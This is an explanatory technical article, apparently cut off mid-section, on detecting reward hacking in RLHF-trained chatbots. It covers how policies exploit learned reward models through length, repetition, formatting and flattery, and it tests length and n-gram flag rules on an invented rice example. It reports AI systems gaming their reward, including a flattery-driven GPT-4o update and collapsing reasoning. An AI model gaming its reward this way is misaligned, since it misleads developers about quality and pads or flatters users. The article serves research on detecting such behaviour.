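# Rule-based flags for reward hacking: length, repetition, formatting and stock phrases

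## How a learned reward gets exploited and what a rule-based flag does

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system scores better on the measure its developers train it against without getting better at the task the measure stands for. With chatbots, the measure is often a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and the hacking tends to take forms that are easy to count. Answers get longer, make the same point twice, break into bullet points or open with a compliment. A few lines of code can detect these habits by counting words or list markers, or by searching for a phrase. Such rules take little computing power and need no new human labels. However, they flag thorough answers as readily as padded ones, so a flag alone does not establish reward hacking.

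### Preference pairs and the reward model

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts with a language model that can already hold a conversation and a large set of preference pairs. Each pair has one prompt, two answers, and a record of which answer a person (or another model standing in for one) picked. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from a course on RLHF, shows a typical pair. The prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. The chosen answer names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The rejected answer mentions light, "the atmosphere and stuff", and basic physics.

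From these pairs the developers train a reward model, which takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. The standard way to fit it goes back to a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Every competitor $i$ has a strength $p_i$, and beats competitor $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. If we write each strength as $e^{r}$, the probability that a judge prefers answer $y^+$ to answer $y^-$ becomes

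$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two answers have the same score, the judge is equally likely to pick either. A score gap of 1 means the judge picks the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log \sigma(\text{gap})$ over the pairs.

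The formula contains only differences between scores, so a raw score of 4.2 is meaningful only in comparison with the score of another answer to the same prompt. The loss also has no term for the reason behind a choice. Any property of the text that helps to predict the choice will lower the loss, whether it is correct physics or sentence length. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) makes the same point about preference learning in general, which can reward attributes that predict the labels but have nothing to do with quality.

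### Training against the score

The language model in training is called the policy. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common procedure, the policy writes a group of answers to one prompt and the reward model scores them all. An update then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The policy therefore learns from the differences between its better-scoring and worse-scoring answers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) ran GRPO for 200 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 16 answers to each prompt. If all 16 answers to a prompt are correct and differ mainly in length, the update can reinforce little other than length.

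Developers usually add a penalty that holds the policy near the reference policy, which is the model as it was before reward training. The policy then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To estimate it, the training code samples answers from the policy, computes the log-probability of each under both models, and averages the difference. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty pulls. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, derives the policy that maximises this objective exactly:

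$$\pi_\star(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Even with a KL penalty, a small bias in the reward model can produce a large bias in the policy. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely under the reference policy, but the reward model scores the longer one 0.3 higher. That difference corresponds to a predicted 57% chance that a human judge would prefer the longer answer. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy produces the longer answer $e^{3}$, or about 20, times as often as the shorter one.

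A policy can also pick up a surface habit with little KL divergence from the reference policy. If the reference policy opens 1% of its answers with "Okay" and the trained policy opens 60% that way but is otherwise unchanged, the divergence is about 2.1 nats per answer (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms). In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) warned that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence. In their experiments, the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, though they thought this might depend on their settings. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that most RLHF implementations still use the penalty as of 2026, but that some recent recipes for tool-using agents, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have dropped it.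 Developers who drop it still have a reason to keep the reference policy, because some of the flags defined below use it as a baseline.

Best-of-$n$ selection is a simpler way to apply a reward model because it needs no training. The policy writes $n$ answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the top one. The divergence from the original policy is exactly $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so picking the best of 21 answers moves the output about as far as the "Okay" habit does. Comparing the winning answers with the average ones shows which features the reward model scores highly, which helps people look for exploits before starting a training run.

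Best-of-$n$ also shows most clearly how the reward model's score can rise while quality falls. Measuring quality requires a gold judgement, which is the verdict the reward model is supposed to predict, such as a careful human preference or a check of correctness. Human verdicts were too expensive for the number of measurements Gao and colleagues needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels and optimised against those. The small models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold gain under best-of-$n$ followed $d(a - bd)$, which peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at $d = a/b$.

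More preference data helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) fitted the peak gold gain to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, using reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Over that range, a 500-fold increase in data raises the square-root term by about 40%.

An exploit, then, is a change in the answers that raises the reward model's score without improving the gold judgement.

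### Why surface features go first

In *Lecture 8*, Lambert points out that a reward model has to fit helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and the annotator's taste into one number. Some of these form much simpler patterns in the data than others. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how simple the pattern is for length on three preference datasets. They calculated how often always picking the longer answer would match the recorded choice, and how strongly the scores of a reward model trained on that data correlated with length among eight answers to the same prompt.

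| Dataset | Source of the labels | Longer answer preferred | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | human annotators | 55.7% | 0.72 |
| Stack | upvotes on Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | generated automatically | 63.1% | 0.67 |

The reward model with the strongest length bias was trained on the dataset with the weakest preference for long answers. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the model's confidence on each training pair over several epochs. On most pairs it stayed near zero, so the model was learning little from them. The pairs it predicted confidently were mostly ones where the longer answer had won, and its confident mistakes were mostly on pairs where the shorter answer had won. Much of the model's length bias seems to have come from a small set of easy, length-biased examples.

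The other half of the explanation is that these traits are easy to produce. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "survivor features" for traits such as verbosity and deferential formatting, which survive the compression into one score and are easier to produce than better reasoning. That seems right, since any policy can add a bulleted list, while correcting a wrong fact takes knowledge that the policy may not have. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) offers some support from methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Smaller models, and models on a tighter KL budget, relied more on simple features like length.

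The best-known case in a commercial product involved flattery. OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 and rolled it back three days later because the model would validate nearly anything a user told it. According to Lambert's *Lecture 9*, a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had overpowered the main rewards. Offline benchmarks looked good and users in A/B tests preferred the new version. Expert testers said it felt off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy. Counting compliments might have missed the worst conversations, but it would have given OpenAI a crude measure of sycophancy.

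### An invented example

The prompt and both answers below are made up. The prompt is "Can I freeze cooked rice?" A plain answer, 24 words long:

> Yes. Let it cool for no more than an hour, freeze it in a sealed bag, and reheat it until it is steaming hot.

An inflated answer, 115 words long:

> Great question! It's smart of you to think about this before storing your food. Yes, you can absolutely freeze cooked rice. Freezing cooked rice is a great way to store cooked rice.
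>
> Here are the **key steps**:
>
> - **Cooling:** Let the rice cool for no more than an hour.
> - **Freezing:** Freeze the rice in a sealed bag.
> - **Reheating:** Reheat the rice until it is steaming hot.
>
> It's important to note that results may vary depending on your situation. In summary, you can absolutely freeze cooked rice: let the rice cool for no more than an hour, freeze the rice in a sealed bag, and reheat the rice until it is steaming hot. I hope this helps!

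Both give the same three instructions. A rule works on the raw text, where double asterisks enclose each bold phrase and a hyphen starts each list item.

### What a flag is

A flag has two parts, a feature and a threshold. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, define a feature as a function $\phi(x,y)$ that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number for some interpretable surface attribute. Word count is one such function, and the number of list items is another. The flag fires when the number passes the threshold:

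$$F(x,y) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \phi(x,y) > \tau, \ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Rules of this form separate good answers from bad ones in real data, though not always in the expected direction. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that searches labelled text for shortcuts, and applies it to RewardBench2, a benchmark of chosen and rejected answers. Most of the rules it found were length thresholds or counts of list items and formatting markers. In the Focus subset, length and formatting were signs of a rejected answer. In the Precise_IF subset, none of 95 candidate rules held up.

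The simplest threshold is the same for every prompt. A limit of 100 words flags the inflated rice answer and passes the plain one, but it also flags nearly every answer to an essay request. Alternatively, one can set the threshold for each prompt using the reference policy's answers. For the rice question, one could sample sixteen reference answers and flag a new answer only if it is longer than all of them. If training has changed nothing, the new answer is equally likely to have any length rank among the seventeen, so the false-alarm rate is at most 1 in 17, about 6%.

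This handles the essay problem but requires sixteen extra answers per prompt. Also, if the reference policy already opens every answer with "Great question!", a relative flag will never catch a trained policy that does the same. An absolute flag would, which is a reason to run both.

Some habits are visible only across many answers. Baldo and colleagues point out that one reply starting with "Okay" is harmless, but it is a problem if most replies start that way. When they trained a policy for clinical counselling on the reward model's score alone, the share of replies opening with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. Their creative-writing policy ended up using the word "galactic" in almost every story, whatever the prompt, but a rule that checks one story at a time would have no good reason to flag the word.

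A batch flag therefore fires on a share or an average. Over $N$ answers, it fires when

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F(x_i,y_i) > \rho,$$

where developers can fix $\rho$ in advance or set it a margin above the reference policy's share on the same prompts. Batches of the size that Baldo and colleagues used, 512 answers, make this quite sensitive. If the reference policy says "Okay" 1% of the time, about five answers in a batch should open with it. A threshold of 5%, or 26 answers, is far outside ordinary variation and would fire long before the habit reached 60%. One complication is that the 512 answers respond to only 32 prompts, and a single odd prompt can supply sixteen similar answers at once. Baldo and colleagues allowed for this by keeping a suspected pattern only if it turned up under at least two prompts.

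### From a flag to an exploit

Even a batch flag does not establish an exploit. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. The feature rose during training. The policy's answers have more of it than the reference policy's answers to the same prompts.
2. The reward model gives a higher score for the feature itself, while the content stays the same.
3. The feature does not improve the gold judgement.

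A rule measures only the increase in a feature, which can have causes other than reward hacking. The reference policy may have been too terse, or the feature may increase as a side effect of a real improvement. For example, a policy that learns to show its working on maths problems will write longer answers even if length itself has no effect on the reward.

Researchers test whether the reward model scores the feature itself by using counterfactual pairs, two versions of one answer that differ as nearly as possible in a single feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) builds them by taking a base answer and amplifying one feature, for instance by lengthening a concise answer with redundant phrases. The two rice answers can't serve as such a pair because they differ in length, repetition, formatting and flattery, so a higher score for the inflated one would not show which of the four raised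 it.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested how padding affects the way reward models rank solutions to school maths problems. For each problem they generated a concise correct solution (171 words on average), a wrong solution (184 words) and a padded correct solution (477 words). For all five reward models, padding changed how often the correct solution ranked above the wrong one, but in different directions. An older model favoured the padded solutions, while several newer ones scored them lower, sometimes low enough to rank a concise wrong solution above them. The same rise in word count can therefore suggest reward hacking under one reward model but need another explanation under a different one. The test may not fully isolate length, because padding can add a step that some readers would want.

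The gold judgement is expensive. Baldo and colleagues used outside benchmarks instead, and treated a falling benchmark score with a rising reward score as the sign of hacking. In counselling, the policy trained on the reward score alone peaked at 3.69 on the benchmark and finished at 3.37. In creative writing, it fell from 58.9 to 54.8. Figures like these are good evidence that exploitation is happening somewhere in the run, but they don't show which feature is responsible, and "Okay" may have played no part.

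Lamparth and colleagues give a stricter test for one feature at a time. A feature is spurious if knowing it does not change the expected quality of a response once the prompt and all the other features are known. They concede that length will often not be spurious by this test, because it carries some real information about quality. People can also dislike features that a reward model favors. Across the features in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the average correlation was +0.36 with trained models' preferences and −0.12 with human preferences.

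## Length and verbosity

A word count takes one line of code, but developers want to catch verbosity, meaning length that adds no information the user needs. Suppose someone adds eleven words to the plain rice answer. They could be useful advice, such as "Freeze it in single portions, and reheat each portion only once", or filler, such as "Great question! I hope this helps, and enjoy your cooked rice!" Both versions come to 35 words, so a rule based only on length can't distinguish them. To interpret a length flag, developers need some idea of what the extra words usually contain and whether the reward model gives a higher score for them.

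### Information and length

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate length from what it carries. They studied GPT-4 as a judge of paired answers, mainly on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 everyday instructions. They proposed that the quality a judge $e$ sees in an answer $z$ to an instruction $x$ has two parts:

$$Q_e(z \mid x) \propto D_e(z \mid x) + H_e(z \mid x).$$

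$D$ is desirability, the probability that the judge will accept the answer. It covers correctness, consistency and toxicity, and does not depend on length. $H$ is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, which tends to grow with the word count. Hu and colleagues measure it as conditional entropy (roughly, how unpredictable the answer is given the instruction).

To test the split, they had GPT-4 answer the same instructions in different styles and compared each style with its ordinary answers, so a win rate of 50% means no difference. Pasting together three copies of the ordinary answer tripled its length without adding information, and the win rate fell below 50%. Long answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost. Prompting for comprehensive coverage raised the win rate to 65.8%, and prompting for brevity lowered it to 16.0%. GPT-4's judgments therefore did not favor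 length as such, at least when the padding was this blatant.

The formula is loose. It adds a probability to an entropy, which have no common unit, and the experiments show only that each part moves the win rate in the expected direction. Entropy also counts an irrelevant fact as information, so only the desirability term can capture the harm from irrelevance. A rule-based flag can detect repeated text, which adds no information by any measure, by comparing parts of the answer with each other. But a program that counts words can't distinguish padding with irrelevant facts from useful detail.

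Hu and colleagues also built a length-matched version of the benchmark, AdapAlpaca. GPT-4 wrote reference answers in five length bands, from 0–200 words up to 800–1,000, and the benchmark compares each test answer with the reference from its own band. The win rate of the comprehensive answers fell from 65.8% to 55.4%, and that of the brief ones rose from 16.0% to 28.4%. The comprehensive answers lost about two-thirds of their lead over 50%, but that loss can't all be attributed to verbosity. Longer reference answers can also contain more information, so matching on length removes some of the benefit of useful detail as well as padding.

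They applied the same comparison to TÜLU 2 models before and after direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The largest model's answers grew from 184 to 267 words, and its win rate rose by 8.3 points, or by 7.0 points against length-matched references. The smallest model's win rate rose by 4.7 points, or by 3.2 points against length-matched references. A length flag would have fired on both models, even though most of their improvement remained after length matching.

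### Four length rules

Let $\ell(y)$ be the length of answer $y$. How much longer one answer is than another depends somewhat on the unit. The inflated rice answer has 4.8 times as many words as the plain one but 5.9 times as many characters, partly because its asterisks and hyphens count as characters. Training code usually measures length in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

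A hard cap is the fixed limit described earlier, and fires when $\ell(y) > L$.

A ratio rule compares the answer with a reference answer $y_0$ to the same prompt, written by a person or sampled from the reference policy, and fires when

$$\frac{\ell(y)}{\ell(y_0)} > k.$$

*AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a similar rule in a system that names the emotions in a video clip. Its metric ignored synonyms, so extra emotion words were not penalized and each added another chance of a match. The model began to produce long lists. The developers tried three penalties, each more lenient than the last, all based on the number of emotion words in the output and in the correct answer. The reliability of a ratio depends on its denominator, though. Suppose the reference policy's answers to the rice question range from 18 to 64 words. With $k = 2$, the inflated answer fails when compared with the shortest of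 them, at 6.4 times its length, but passes when compared with the longest, at 1.8 times its length.

A per-prompt z-score avoids relying on a single answer. One samples several answers from the reference policy, takes their mean length $\mu_x$ and standard deviation $s_x$, and flags the new answer when

$$z = \frac{\ell(y) - \mu_x}{s_x} > k.$$

If eight reference answers to the rice question have 18, 22, 25, 30, 34, 40, 47 and 64 words, their mean length is 35 words and the standard deviation is 15.1. The plain answer has a z-score of −0.7 and the inflated one 5.3. Taking logarithms first is safer because lengths usually have a long right tail. This lowers the inflated answer's z-score to 3.0, just enough to trigger a flag at a threshold of 3.

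The mean and standard deviation should come from the reference policy, not from the group of answers under test. If an answer is one of the $n$ answers used to compute them, its z-score can never exceed $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$. For a group of eight, that limit is 2.47, so a threshold of 3 would never flag an answer, however long it was.

The fourth rule comes from *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's October report on a family of models that it trained on coding and other agent tasks. The rule subtracts a penalty from the reward during training, but it converts easily into a flag. For each prompt, the policy writes $G$ answers. If the share that succeed is above a minimum $A$, the code takes the lengths of the successful answers and sets $\ell^\star$ to a chosen percentile of them. Each successful answer $i$, with original reward $R_i$, then receives

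$$\tilde R_i = R_i - X\left[\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\ell_i/\ell^\star - 1 - \delta}{s - \delta},\,0,\,1\right)\right]^{\gamma}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the excess over $\ell^\star$ allowed without penalty, $s$ is the excess at which the penalty stops growing, and $X$ is the largest possible deduction. The clip function keeps the fraction between 0 and 1, and an exponent $\gamma$ above 1 reduces the penalty for moderate excess. Failed answers keep their original reward, and so do all answers to prompts where too few succeeded, so the model can still explore on hard problems.

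Suppose a group of eight correct answers to the rice question contains the plain one, the inflated one and six others of 30, 34, 38, 42, 50 and 64 words. The median is 40 words. With $\delta = 0.25$, $s = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, every answer of up to 50 words keeps its full reward. The 64-word answer receives 20% of the maximum deduction, and the inflated answer receives 93%. Used as a flag, the rule marks any answer over 50 words.

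| Rule | Invented setting | Plain answer (24 words) | Inflated answer (115 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cap | 100 words | passes | flagged |
| Ratio | 30-word reference, limit 2 | 0.8, passes | 3.8, flagged |
| Z-score | mean 35, deviation 15.1, limit 3 | −0.7, passes | 5.3, flagged |
| MiMo quantile rule | median 40, tolerance 25% | no deduction | 93% of the maximum deduction |

All four rules give the same result here because the example is easy. Their results differ once training has changed most of the answers. If six of the eight answers in the group had 115 words, the median would also be 115 and the MiMo rule would deduct nothing, while a z-score against the reference policy would still flag all six. Using a lower percentile would help the MiMo rule only while the group still contained a few short successful answers. The MiMo rule also needs a way to check success. Coding tasks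 come with tests, but in open-ended chat, such as the question about rice, the rule would need an extra judgement that the other three don't. Xiaomi's report credits the penalty with better generalisation and slower growth in length. Length still grew, and the models' benchmark scores generally rose along with their token counts.

Limiting the length penalty to correct answers matters a good deal in training. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the standard reward for concise reasoning as $1 - \gamma\,\ell(y)$ for a correct answer, where $\gamma$ is here a small constant, and 0 for a wrong one. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) reports experiments that also penalised wrong answers for length, with a weight of 0, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10, while keeping a fixed bonus for short correct answers. Every run with a nonzero weight collapsed, meaning that reasoning shrank below a floor (500 tokens on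 one maths benchmark, for example) and accuracy stayed at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps or more. The run with zero weight did not collapse. A likely reason is that when all the answers to a hard problem are wrong, their rewards differ only by length, so GRPO reinforces the shortest wrong answer.

A policy rewarded for approaching a set token count can pad its output with repetition, according to *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that suggests search queries. The report also notes that a short output may be concise or may be a guess made without using the input, and no rule can distinguish these cases by length.

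### Which way the reward model leans

None of these rules shows whether the reward model scores long answers higher. The padding experiment by Fein and colleagues tests this most directly, and its full results show that reward models differ widely.

Three of the five reward models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and differ in their base models, which are Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B. A fourth, from the Allen Institute for AI, is also built on Llama 3.1 8B. The fifth is an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, a smaller type of network. The maths problems came from the GSM8K collection and suit the purpose because their solutions can be made much longer or shorter and still be correct.

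Llama 3.1 8B Instruct attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers sampled one correct and one wrong solution from these attempts. The same model was then told to rewrite the correct solution, explaining each step thoroughly, adding context and making it at least two to three times longer. This raised the average length from 171 words to 477. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one. If padding made no difference, the two columns of percentages would match.

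| Reward model | Concise correct solution wins | Padded correct solution wins | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

The DeBERTa model could not tell right from wrong when the solutions were of similar length, scoring 49.5%, which is about chance. It scored 83.7% when the correct solution was padded, almost certainly because it preferred longer solutions. Testing it on padded wrong solutions would have settled this, but the experiment did not include any. The four newer models all did well when the correct solution was concise and worse when it was padded. The Allen Institute model ranked a short wrong solution above a long correct one 44% of the time. The newer models'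 developers had curated their training data to remove the preference for verbosity, and they seem to have overcorrected.

One might object that the rewriting could have introduced mistakes, which a good reward model ought to mark down. A second step in the experiment speaks against this as the main explanation. Inside each reward model, Fein and colleagues took the average internal activation for padded solutions, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the result to a direction $\mathbf{p}$ of length 1. They then removed that direction from every activation $\mathbf{h}$ before the model computed its score:

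$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}.$$

The DeBERTa model's win rate on padded solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, and the Allen Institute model's rose from 56.2% to 75.5%. For the four newer models, the win rate on concise solutions changed by less than one percentage point. If the penalty had mostly reflected scattered mistakes, removing one shared direction should not have restored so much. The direction may capture the style of the rewrites as well as their length, so this doesn't measure length alone.

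Correlating scores with lengths over a benchmark is a poor substitute for such experiments, because the correlation mixes the effect of padding with that of useful detail. When it pools answers to different prompts, it also compares scores that have no common zero point. The Skywork Llama model gave padded answers lower scores on GSM8K, yet across the answers in RewardBench2 its scores had a positive rank correlation with length, of 0.27. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) found a stronger correlation, 0.53, for a standard reward model on another benchmark, although the training data had no explicit preference for length. The best of the corrections it tested only reduced this to 0.47.

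Hu and colleagues tested ten reward models, and all ten gave comprehensive answers the highest average score and brief ones the lowest. The researchers interpreted this as length bias. But they also say that comprehensive answers contain more information, so a reward model unaffected by length might well have ranked them the same way.

A developer can test whether the reward model favors or penalizes padding by taking a few hundred of the reference policy's answers to training prompts, padding each one without adding content, and recording the share of pairs in which the padded version scores higher. With 400 pairs, the standard error of that share is at most 2.5 percentage points. The developer can also record the average score gap, because the policy responds to the size of the gap as well as its sign. If the padded version scores higher clearly more than half the time, a rise in length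 during training is some evidence of an exploit. If it usually scores lower, the rise probably has another cause, such as added detail that the reward model scores highly, and the developer should watch for answers that are getting too short.

### Prompts that call for detail

Length rules are most likely to do harm where users want long answers. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that the length users want depends on the prompt. Someone who asks for an explanation fit for a five-year-old usually wants a fairly full one, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy wants a short factual answer.

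They trained four reward models on the WebGPT comparisons. One was ordinary. For a second, "Bal", they balanced the training pairs so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. The third, ODIN, learns separate scores for quality and length and throws the length score away. Their own method, ALBM, keeps both and learns from the prompt how much length should count:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + w(x)\,l(x,y),$$

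where $q$ is the quality score, $l$ the length score and $w$ the weight. They then trained a policy against each reward model.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors where people chose the longer answer | Errors where people chose the shorter answer | Policy's answer length, compared with before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | +32% |
| Bal | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | −37% |
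| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | +4% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | +15% |

Bu and colleagues call the pairs where people chose the longer answer "length-sensitive", and the error rate on these pairs more than doubled after debiasing. Much of that increase follows from the definition. A reward model that always picked the longer answer would make no errors on these pairs and get all the others wrong, so any correction of a length bias has to raise the error rate on these pairs and lower it on the others. The label also doesn't establish that the prompt needed detail, since people may have chosen the longer answer because it was right. The fall of three to four points in overall accuracy is better evidence that Bal and ODIN removed something useful.

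The trained policies show the same pattern. GPT-4o compared each one's answers with the ordinary policy's. The Bal policy lost 45% of comparisons and won 25%, with the rest tied. On length-sensitive prompts it lost 56% and won 20%. ODIN's policy won about as often as it lost overall, and ALBM's won 37% and lost 28%. ALBM's answers were shorter on average than the ordinary policy's, so GPT-4o was not simply choosing the longer text.

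A length flag would have misclassified two of these four policies. The ordinary policy's answers grew by a third, enough to trigger many relative length rules, yet GPT-4o preferred that policy to its starting point by 50% to 16%. The Bal policy was the worst of the four, but its answers shrank by more than a third, so a rule that flags only long answers would have missed it.

A fixed penalty has a similar trade-off. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested one that subtracts 0.001 from the score per character, which would lower the inflated rice answer's score by about 0.54 more than the plain one's. On RewardBench, a set of paired answers with known verdicts, the penalty raised the accuracy of a reward model called FsfairX from 77.9% to 85.1% on pairs where the better answer was shorter, and lowered it from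 95.1% to 93.5% where the better answer was longer. Overall accuracy rose three points, so even a crude correction can help a reward model with a strong length bias. A second model, GRM, started with almost no length bias (89.9% and 89.3% on the two groups) and gained only 0.2 points overall.

Shinoda and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B on preferences labelled by GRM, with and without the penalty. The penalty cut the average answer from 2,193 to 1,571 characters and the win rate on AlpacaEval from 47.5% to 40.2%, but the length-adjusted win rate rose from 37.5% to 44.5%. Which win rate to believe depends on how much of the lost text users would have missed, which neither measures.

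### Long reasoning

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning, often thousands of tokens long, before the answer. Extra length in this reasoning may be necessary work. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Context*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long documents and tested it on CL-bench, a benchmark of 1,899 tasks. An answer counts only if it meets every item on a checklist. After supervised training, the model scored 22.8%. Reinforcement learning, with the share of checklist items met as the reward, raised the score to 24.6%.

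It also lengthened the median reasoning trace from 7,626 to 10,481 tokens and the median answer from 1,492 to 2,569. The model failed slightly more of the checklist items that forbid invented content, and the researchers suspected reward hacking. They repeated the run with a length penalty that started at 8,000 tokens of reasoning and grew linearly, reducing the reward to zero at 16,000.

| Training | CL-bench score | Median reasoning tokens | Median answer tokens |
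|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 22.80% | 7,626 | 1,492 |
| Plus reinforcement learning | 24.60% | 10,481 | 2,569 |
| Plus reinforcement learning with a length penalty | 20.91% | 4,012 | 1,754 |
| Plus reinforcement learning with a bonus for complete success | 22.80% | 14,398 | 2,116 |

The penalty lowered the score by 3.7 points, from 24.60% to below the model's starting score of 22.80%. If the tasks are treated as independent, each score has a standard error of about one point, so the 3.7-point drop is hard to attribute to chance, but the drop below the starting score could be noise. The median trace ended up half as long as the length at which the penalty began. Possibly the policy can't predict which problems will produce long traces, so it learns to shorten its reasoning on all of them.

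A length flag on the original run would have correctly detected that the outputs had grown, but treating it as proof of an exploit would have been a mistake, because the score went up. More reasoning did not always help, however. The last run, whose reward averaged the share of checklist items met and a bonus for meeting all of them, produced the longest reasoning but no improvement over supervised training. It makes sense to flag the reasoning and the answer separately, since padding in the answer wastes the reader's time, while long reasoning may be necessary. Wu and colleagues also used the same penalty threshold for every prompt. A rule like MiMo's, which compares each success with other successes on the same problem, might have done less damage, but they did not try one. Length penalties can also have side effects on style. In an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, one shortened the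 answers and made the policy overconfident.

Reasoning can also collapse without a length penalty. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model whose reward depended only on the final true-or-false label. Over training, its explanations shrank from roughly 250 words to fewer than 50, and some had almost no content. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a model that had to pick the better of two research ideas ended up writing nine tokens per response, just enough to give its choice in the required format. Its reward dropped sharply, then recovered to about its earlier level.

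Both papers call this reward hacking, but whether it is an exploit depends on what the developers wanted. A model that gets the label right in nine tokens is efficient if only the label matters, but if moderators also need reasons they can check, the reward left out part of the task. A rule can at least alert someone to such a collapse if it has a lower limit as well as an upper one, for instance by flagging an answer when $|z| > k$ on the logarithm of its length.

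## Repeated content

Repetition is the only kind of padding that a simple program can catch directly, but repetition takes four forms, and no single rule catches them all.

A verbatim loop repeats one word or passage over and over. Lambert's example is an early chat model that wrote "Javascript, Javascript, Javascript" and kept going. A near-verbatim repeat copies whole clauses with small changes. The summary in the inflated rice answer does this by running the three list items together without their labels. Restatement makes the same point in other words or repeats the user's question. "Freezing cooked rice is a great way to store cooked rice" adds almost nothing to the sentence before it. Repetition can also occur across answers, when a phrase that is harmless in any one answer turns up in hundreds of them.

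### Counting repeats within an answer

An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words or tokens. If $G_n(y)$ is the list of all n-grams in an answer and $U_n(y)$ is the set of different ones, the share of repeated n-grams is

$$\mathrm{rep}_n(y) = 1 - \frac{|U_n(y)|}{|G_n(y)|}.$$

If case and punctuation are ignored, the plain rice answer has 22 trigrams (three-word sequences), all different, so its share of repeated trigrams is zero. The inflated answer has 113 trigrams, 90 of them distinct, so its share is 20.4%. All 23 repeats are in the closing summary.

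Distinct-n is close to the reverse of this measure. It divides the number of different n-grams by the total number of words:

$$\text{distinct-}n(y) = \frac{|U_n(y)|}{\ell(y)}.$$

For single words, this ratio (distinct-1) is 21/24 = 0.88 for the plain answer and 62/115 = 0.54 for the inflated one. Part of that gap comes from length alone, because words like "the" and "it" recur in any text, so distinct-1 falls as answers get longer. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025), a study of phrases that language models overuse, corrected for length partly by counting different words inside a moving window of 500 tokens.

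The compression ratio is the size of the compressed text divided by its original size. Programs such as gzip replace a repeat of a recent passage with a pointer to the earlier copy, so a thousand repetitions of "Javascript" shrink to less than 2% of their original size. The ratio doesn't require choosing $n$. It works poorly on very short answers because the compressed file's fixed overhead makes up much of its size. Ordinary prose also compresses well, so the threshold should be based on the reference policy's answers.

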